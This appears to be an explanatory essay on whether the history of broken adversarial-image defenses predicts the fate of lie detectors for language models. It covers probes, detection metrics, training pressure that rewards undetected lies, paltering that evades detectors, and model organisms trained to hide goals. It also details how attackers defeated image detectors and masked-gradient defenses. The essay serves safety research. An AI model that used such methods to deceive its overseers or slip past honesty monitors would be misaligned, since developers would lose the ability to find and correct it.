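# What the history of adversarial example defenses predicts for AI lie detection

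## Adversarial examples, lie detectors and optimization pressure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs, such as one in which a person still sees a panda but an image classifier returns the label "gibbon". Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2013, and most have failed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing a defense "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

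Lie detectors for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer technology. A lie detector is any method that scores whether a model's statement is a lie. Developers check a model largely by questioning it and watching how it behaves in tests, so a model that deceives them could pass. The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation that builds such detectors, argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a reliable detector would let developers find a bad model, change the training and try again, whereas without one they might get only one chance.

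Image classifiers and lie detectors both sort inputs into classes, and a person or process may gain when either sorts an input wrongly.

### Fooling an image classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of the pixels and returns a probability for each possible label, say 0.9 for "panda" and 0.02 for "gibbon". These probabilities depend on the classifier's parameters, which are millions of adjustable numbers. To set them, developers use a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a picture of a panda, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gave "panda" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

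The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each adjustable number changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient for the parameters, using many images, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Lecture notes from MIT compare this with an attack, which uses the same kind of computation to raise the loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make loss(θ, x, y) small while the image x and its correct label y stay fixed. In an attack, the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a change δ to the image that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) large.

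An adversarial change to an image can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by 0.007 on their network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network then misclassified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Whether a defense works depends on what the attacker may do. An attacker who could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon would always win, but this would prove nothing about the defense. Researchers therefore state a threat model: what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. In the usual threat model for images, the attacker wants any wrong label and may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything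 about how the defense works, an old rule in cryptography. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defense it targets. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model, so a better attack found later can only lower it.

Few people think that limiting an attacker to changes of size at most ε describes real criminals well. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that someone with enough access to edit pixels on their way into a system might as well edit the system's answer. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is very limited, but they defend it because it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a defense, and because a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic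 ones.

### What counts as a lie

Under the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). Research on language models mostly keeps the statement and the belief but drops the intention, since intentions are even harder to establish in a model than beliefs. A lie in this sense is a statement the model believes to be false, whatever it meant to achieve by it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), for example, set out to detect such statements, which it calls "knowing falsehoods".

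So whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. Someone who says in good faith that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and is wrong, has made an error rather than lied. The same goes for a model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date. A true statement can also be a lie. In a story by Sartre that the encyclopedia retells, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery when he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

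Philosophers call misleading someone with true statements paltering. For example, when John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Paltering is not lying on the traditional definition, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude it. A model could therefore deceive its users by carefully selecting facts, without ever triggering a perfect lie detector.

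*Telling FIBS* accepts several kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may contain the fact, as when a software tool reports a failed test and the model then tells the user that the test passed. The model may give one answer without pressure and the opposite answer under pressure. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training.

Sometimes the text alone cannot show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a known bad behavior so that they can test detection methods. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it, so only that model was lying.

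Even a model's training record can mislead researchers about whether it is lying. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

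It was easier to confirm that a defense had failed in image research than it is in lie detection. Anyone can see that an altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so there was little dispute about whether an attack had worked. When a lie detector misses a statement labeled as a lie, the detector may have failed or the label may be wrong.

### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest, a linear probe, takes the list h for one token at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

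score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. Researchers fit w and b on examples of lies and honest statements.

A probe is a white-box detector, which means it reads the model's internals. A black-box detector reads only text and is usually a second language model acting as a judge. Cooney and colleagues had their judge rate its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and counted 8 or more as a lie. White-box detectors are attractive because they might distinguish an honest denial from a lie with identical wording, which is impossible from the denials alone.

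Like an image classifier, a probe has a loss and a gradient, so anyone with access to the probe can compute which direction the activations would have to move to lower the lie score. This is the technical basis for the comparison with adversarial examples. The comparison is limited because the model computes the activations itself, so changing them requires changing the text or the model.

### How to score a lie detector

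Take an invented detector that has scored 100 lies and 100 honest statements, with the scores falling into three bands.

| Detector's score | Lies | Honest statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 1 |
| Medium | 30 | 19 |
| Low | 10 | 80 |

The detector flags a statement when its score is above a chosen threshold. A strict threshold, which flags only the high band, has a true positive rate (the share of lies flagged) of 60% and a false positive rate (the share of honest statements wrongly flagged) of 1%. A loose threshold, which also flags the medium band, raises these to 90% and 20%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest statements, is (60 + 99) / 2 = 79.5% for the strict threshold and (90 + 80) / 2 = 85% for the loose one. Guessing would give 50%.

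AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest statement, counting ties as half. The table's 100 lies and 100 honest statements form 10,000 pairs. The lie scores higher in 8,340 of them and ties in 1,430, so the AUROC is (8,340 + 715) / 10,000, or about 0.91. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Telling FIBS*, one probe separated the two model organisms' denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

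The loose threshold has higher balanced accuracy, but it may be useless in practice because real lies may be rare. Among 100,000 statements of which 100 are lies, it would flag 90 lies and 19,980 honest statements. The strict threshold would flag 60 lies and 999 honest statements, few enough for a team of reviewers to read. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate near 1% and measure how many lies the detector still catches.

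Balanced accuracy can also fall much further than AUROC under distribution shift, when the data a detector is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would be classified as lies. When they switched from models prompted to lie to models they had trained to lie, the median AUROC of one established probe fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance. The probe still ranked lies above honest statements more often than not, but the threshold was now in the wrong place to separate them.

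All these measures are averages over a fixed collection of statements, whereas robust accuracy measures performance on each input under the worst change an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker looks for it directly. A high AUROC is therefore little evidence of how well a detector works when something is searching for lies it misses.

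### Where the pressure on a lie detector comes from

Optimization pressure is any process that searches for, trains or selects behavior based partly on a detector's verdict. Training is the most direct form. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends on a lie detector, the model can earn it by being honest or by telling a lie that the detector misses.

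An earlier FAR.AI paper, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), quantifies this incentive. It simulates a cheap rater who prefers a persuasive lie to the truth, and an expensive, reliable one who steps in only when the detector flags an answer. The truth is worth 1, a flagged lie −1 and an unflagged lie 2. A standard formula, e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth)), converts these values into the probability that the rating favors the lie, which is about 73% for an unflagged lie and 12% for a flagged one. If the detector catches nearly every lie, lying earns less than telling the truth on average, but an undetected lie still earns the highest reward.

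Developers can apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed the written reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic had meant to keep that reasoning out of the reward so that it would stay informative for people monitoring the model. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

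Developers also exert optimization pressure when they use a detector's score to choose among finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that this pressure is much milder than that of training against the detector. Suppose that 10 of 100 models trained by different recipes are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers want, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a developer who discards failures and keeps the first model to pass has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a trivial change to do so, nearly every model passes and the chance drops back to about 10%.

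The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott says the 10% figure is a judgement about what training would do. Real developers also fall somewhere between his two cases, because they use the scores of past attempts to decide what to try next.

Choosing among detectors is also a form of selection. Researchers try many layers, probe designs and settings and keep the detector that scores best, but it may have scored best because of quirks in the test lies. The usual precaution is to tune on one set of examples and report results on another, as Cooney and colleagues did with separate questions and separate prompts.

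Mucsányi and colleagues describe people who try to get forbidden information out of a chatbot. They can write any prompt, but they know only the answers they have seen. An outside user who wants a model to produce false statements that a detector passes is in much the same position, and normally can't see the detector's score.

That user resembles an attacker who alters an image, because the input changes while the model stays fixed, though no ε limits how much the user can change. Training instead alters the model itself, and with it the activations that a probe reads on every statement the model later makes. The closest equivalent to ε in training is a cap on how far the model may drift from its starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues set one using KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same text.

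In other respects, training is a weaker adversary than an image attacker. The attacker follows the classifier's gradient straight to a mistake, whereas reinforcement learning ordinarily provides only a reward for each answer, and the model has to remain good at its other work. FAR.AI's deception team expects a model in ordinary reinforcement learning to be less able to evade a probe than a black-box monitor, because training puts less pressure on the model's internals than on its outputs, and because suppressing existing internal representations tends to damage its abilities. But Cooney and colleagues did not train any model against their detectors, which they list as a limitation of their study.

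Researchers published defenses against adversarial images, others broke them with attacks designed for each one, and the proposed repairs failed too. Does that history predict what will happen to AI lie detectors?

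## 2013 to 2017: the first defenses and the first detectors of altered images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return that label. They found such a change for every image and network they tried, and people could hardly see the difference. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified a set of altered photographs of other things as "ostrich".

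Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On a small network that read handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.058 per pixel (where 0 is black and 1 is white) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that a directed search finds easily but random sampling around an image almost never hits.

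Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks that had learned from different images, which researchers call transfer. The rate varied a lot. About 20% of the digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second one with half as many units per layer, but only about 7% of those altered to fool the second network also fooled the first. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can prepare altered images on their own network and then use them on another whose internals they have never seen.

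### The fast gradient sign step

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step was often enough:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the image of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon.

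A classifier that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x, shows why such small changes add up. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds ε times the absolute value of that input's weight, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the absolute weights average 0.01, they add up to 30.72. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the score rises by about 0.96. Reversing the changes lowers the score by the same amount. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the logistic function σ, that is enough to take a probability of 62% down to 38%.

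If the attacker instead moved each input up or down at random, the contributions would mostly cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the score would typically move by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, over thousands of activations, so its score can also move a lot if something pushes many activations slightly in the right directions.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the step to work, and their experiments support this. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two image collections on which researchers tested most defenses of this period. MNIST contains 70,000 small gray images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, such as trucks and frogs. One step with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images, and one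 step with ε = 0.1 made another misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Defensive distillation

Among the early defenses, defensive distillation had some of the most impressive results. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, built it on the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit for label i, the probability of that label is

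e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

They first trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. A badly written 7, for example, might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. Finally, they set the second network's temperature back to 1 for use. The softer labels were meant to stop the network from fitting its training images too tightly, so that small changes to an image would change its output less.

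They tested this on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels by altering at most 112 input values. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

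That same month, Carlini and Wagner, two researchers at Berkeley, broke defensive distillation. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that a slightly modified version of the original attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, but Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

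The original test had missed the weakness because of how computers store small numbers. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division by T. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. If an ordinary network gives a digit a logit of 5 for "7" and 0 for "1", the probability of "1" is about 0.7%, and the attacker can compute which pixels would raise it. In the distilled network, the logits might be 500 and 0. When the temperature is set back to 1, the probability of "1" is around 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so an attack that relies on it can't determine which pixels to change.

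Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient. The division does not change which logit is the largest, so an image that fools the network with the division also fools it without the division.

Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, and took this as evidence that the network was less sensitive to changes in its input. But the network was about as easy to fool as before. The attacker's usual method of finding changes that would fool it had just stopped working. Researchers came to call this gradient masking.

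A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner presented three stronger attacks that always succeeded against distilled networks on both collections. They measured the size of a change, or distortion, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so turning one grayscale pixel from black to white counts as 1. Distillation raised the average distortion needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But raising the temperature had no effect on the distortion their attack needed, although it had seemed to reduce the attack success rate from 91% to 0.45% in the original test.

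They also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made altered digits that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and nearly all of these transferred to the distilled network. The fast gradient sign method kept failing against distilled networks even after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. An attack's unexplained failure is therefore poor evidence that a defense works.

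Two of the defense's inventors accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it, and proposed a revised version.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Since nobody had managed to make networks classify altered images correctly, some researchers tried to detect the images instead. A system that flags an altered image can refuse to answer or ask a person to check it. A later proof showed that detecting altered images is closely related to classifying them correctly, although detection looks easier. Detection is also the closer parallel to AI lie detection, because a detector leaves the model's answer unchanged and indicates whether to trust it.

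Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, or an extra label in the original network, to recognize altered images. Three used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of standard patterns, ordered from most to least variable across images. Two applied other statistical tests. The last two blurred the image or added randomness to the network, on the theory that an altered image would then lose its wrong label.

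They considered three attackers. The first did not know the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew its type and how the defender had trained it, but had to train a copy on other data.

The table gives the results for the first two attackers. Without a defense, the average distortion was 2.05 on MNIST and roughly 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
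|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distortion 2.26 on MNIST |
| Second network reading the image | 98% accuracy on MNIST | Always succeeds; distortion 2.31 on MNIST |
| Second network reading inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Succeeds; distortion 0.23 on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
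| Classifier limited to the main components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | No test needed |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Finds no difference | No test needed |
| Density of inner-layer values | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; distortion 3.81 on MNIST |
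| Random changes to the network (dropout) | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; distortion 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undoes 80% of attacks | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

By Carlini and Wagner's count, six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, people could not tell the successful altered images from the originals, whichever detector was attacked.

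Carlini and Wagner usually attacked a detector by merging it with the classifier into one function. This function had the ten ordinary labels plus an eleventh, "flagged as altered." If the detector flagged an image, the eleventh label got the highest score. Otherwise, the classifier's original choice did. An attack that could make a classifier return any chosen label could therefore target a wrong ordinary label in the combined function, and any image that received that label had fooled both the classifier and the detector.

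One detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Altered MNIST digits differed clearly from the originals in the least important principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the images, where pixels are nearly always exactly zero and attacks tended to change them slightly. The difference had looked like a general property of adversarial examples, but it disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such blank border.

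### The detector that read the inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) described the closest precedent for a lie-detection probe in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained an image classifier as usual and then froze it. They made an altered copy of every training image, ran both versions through the classifier, and trained a small second network to use the numbers computed at one of the classifier's inner layers to tell the originals from the altered copies. Researchers build lie-detection probes in much the same way, though a probe is often linear and this detector had several layers.

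The first results were good. On a CIFAR-10 test set with equal numbers of altered and original images, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. For most attacks, it worked best when attached to a middle layer of the classifier. Detectors trained on a strong attack usually also caught similar, weaker ones, but those trained on a weak attack were less reliable against stronger ones.

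Metzen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which few of their contemporaries did. Their attacker followed a mixture of two gradients, one that pushed the classifier towards a mistake and one that lowered the detector's score. With the right mixture, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. They then hardened the detector by training it on attacks that kept adjusting to it, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every mixture they tried.

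When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector, it caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. It caught only 81% of their own stronger attacks, with a false positive rate of 28% (a balanced accuracy of 76.5%), even though the attacker knew nothing about the detector. In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini still told researchers to stop relying on the fast gradient sign method alone.

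An attacker with full knowledge defeated the rebuilt detector completely. The average distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible.

This result calls for some caution. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train, and they had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code, so some of the weak scores against unaware attackers may come from the rebuilding. They also report no attack on the hardened version. But the main finding, that reading the inner layers did not by itself protect a detector from an attacker who could compute its gradient, doesn't depend on their copy. Metzen and colleagues had already found that the plain version failed against an attacker who knew about it.

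### The detector that resisted best

The most resistant of the ten detectors used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it processes an image. The detector ran each image through the network repeatedly (30 times in Carlini and Wagner's tests) and measured how much the answers varied. An ordinary image should get the same answer nearly every time. The answers for an altered image should vary more, because it depends on a delicate combination of small changes.

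Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge of the detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They could have stopped there and reported a partly successful defense. But they found that the detector's uncertainty score varied too widely for their search to balance it against the other goals. They then chose a set of fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for one image that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time.

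The attack on dropout, however, needed about five times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10, though people still could not see the change. On MNIST the change was close to visible. Carlini and Wagner call the MNIST distortion of 3.68 the largest that any of the defenses required, but their figure for the density detector is 3.81. That detector was useless on CIFAR-10, so dropout was still the better defense overall. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defenses that they had not completely broken. They thought it worked because an attacker who can't predict its random choices is in nearly the same position as one who can't see inside the network.

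Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. In the tests with limited knowledge, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on different images, attacked the copy, and tried the results on the real one. Against the inner-layer detector, 84% of the altered images also evaded the real detector, and 98% did when the attacker allowed 28% more distortion. Against the dropout detector, 90% did, or 98% with 15% more distortion. But these attackers knew the type of detector and how it had been trained, and they had full access to the classifier when it was a separate network. Someone typing prompts into a chatbot usually has none of this knowledge or access.

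### Combining weak defenses

Three detectors that each miss 10% of altered images, independently of one another, would all miss the same image only once in a thousand times. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, 2017) tested whether combinations of this kind hold up against an attacker who knows about them.

They attacked three combinations, and all three failed. The designers of two had chosen the parts to complement each other. The third joined three detectors that different groups had developed separately.

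Feature squeezing, one of the designed combinations, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer shades of color and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the shades should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at detecting MNIST digits altered by attackers who did not know about the defense.

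He and colleagues first attacked each part separately, using images from a sample of 100 per collection. Reducing MNIST digits to pure black and white raised the attack's average distortion from 1.38 to 3.86, but the attack still succeeded on every image. The smoothing filter that had worked best for the designers did not raise the distortion. The full combination was not much harder to fool than the color reduction alone.

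An attacker could evade all three separately developed detectors at once with only slightly more distortion than the strongest one required by itself. The once-in-a-thousand estimate assumes the detectors make independent mistakes, but the attacker was searching for images that all three would miss. He and colleagues also found that altered images made to evade one defense often evaded others, which may be why adding detectors helped so little.

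## From 2018: gradient masking and attacks designed for the defense

By 2018, designers of new defenses often tested them against repeated attacks instead of a single fast gradient sign step. A common choice was projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. Many new defenses seemed to withstand these attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that most of the defenses they examined seemed strong because of gradient masking, which had also made defensive distillation look strong.

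### A staircase with no slope

A very small classifier is enough to produce the effect. Take the weighted sum from the earlier example, s = w · x, with 3,072 inputs whose absolute weights add up to 30.72. Suppose the classifier answers "dog" when s is at least 0.5 and "cat" when it is lower. A defender now adds a staircase function, which rounds the score down to a tenth:

q(s) = floor(10s) / 10

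This changes no labels, because q(s) is at least 0.5 exactly when s is.

A photograph of a dog has s = 0.53, so q(s) = 0.5. The gradient for input i is q′(s) · wᵢ, the slope of the staircase times that input's weight. The staircase is flat at 0.53, so the gradient is zero for every input. Each step of the attack therefore adds α · sign(0) = 0, and after a thousand steps the image has not changed. The same thing happens for almost every image, so a researcher would conclude that the attack never succeeds, however large an ε they allowed.

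But a tiny change is enough to change this dog's label to cat. If the attacker moves every input by 1/255 against the sign of its weight, s falls by 30.72/255, or about 0.12. The score drops from 0.53 to 0.41, which the staircase rounds to 0.4, a score labeled cat.

To find this change, the attacker replaces the staircase with a smooth function that roughly follows it, such as the straight line q̃(s) = s. The line has a slope of 1, so the gradient for input i becomes wᵢ, which gives a direction for every pixel. The attacker uses the line only to compute the gradient. The real staircase still determines the label, so a successful image defeats the actual defense. With ε = 8/255, s can move by 0.96, enough to flip the label of any image with a score between 0 and 1. For those images, robust accuracy is zero, although it appeared perfect under the first attack.

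Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation. They used it on a defense called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed brightness and is constant everywhere else, so ordinary gradient descent fails. The defense's designers had built an attack for these encoded values, which left the classifier 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. When Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp to compute the gradient, accuracy fell to 0%. The attack was many times less effective when they also used the ramp to compute the label.

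### Three kinds of masking

Thermometer encoding produces what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because part of the defense is discontinuous or introduces numerical errors.

Other defenses randomize the image or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. One defense resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random before classifying it. Its designers' best attack, which used a small set of fixed patterns, reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew fresh random changes t₁, …, tₙ at every step and averaged their gradients:

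∇ₓ E[loss(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ loss(tᵢ(x))

This method is called expectation over transformation. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when an altered image counted as a success only if it fooled the defense ten times out of ten. Another defense randomly switched off parts of the network, and averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat it. Its designers had tested it only against a single-step attack.

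The third kind comes from long computations. The gradient through a chain of calculations is a product of slopes, so it is about 10⁻³⁰ after a hundred stages with a slope of 0.5 and about 10³⁰ after a hundred with a slope of 2. PixelDefend used a model of natural images to move each picture, pixel by pixel, towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it. The designers thought an attack on the whole system was impractical because the gradients would vanish, and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by computing gradients through a smooth substitute for the chain.

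Their case study covered nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. They left out two other defenses that had mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers without access to the network. ImageNet, in the table, is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

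| Defense | Type of masking | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
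| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the image collections and the permitted changes differ. Athalye and colleagues count six defenses as fully circumvented and one, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented. Defense-GAN replaces each digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found altered digits that the generator could produce, so a perfect version of the defense would have left them unchanged and had an accuracy of zero on them. The real version did not always find the closest digit, and these errors happened to spoil many of the attacks.

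Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far an input lies from its neighbors. Unlike with the other methods, its designers offered it as a way to detect altered images rather than as a defense. Defeating it did not require an adaptive attack, because it missed altered images that the classifier labeled with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know the detector existed.

The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images with their correct labels. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed, although the claim for the cascade version was only about 16%. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding did worse than adversarial training alone. Its designers had reported 80% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%. The network had trained against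 the designers' weak attack and so had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Warning signs, and a defense without any

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- A single step fools the classifier more often than a repeated attack, which ought to be stronger.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access, who could have used the same attack.
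- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random search finds altered images where an attack that follows the gradient finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.

The staircase classifier would show at least the third and fifth signs. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign in its designers' own results, where it was 80% accurate against their direct attack but 67% accurate on images altered to fool a different network.

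These five signs are reasons for suspicion, and Athalye and colleagues cautioned that they may not cover every case. Even so, it became common for designers to conclude that masking was not the source of a defense's robustness if the defense showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defense called parametric noise injection. This defense adds random noise inside the network, learns how strong the noise should be, and uses adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

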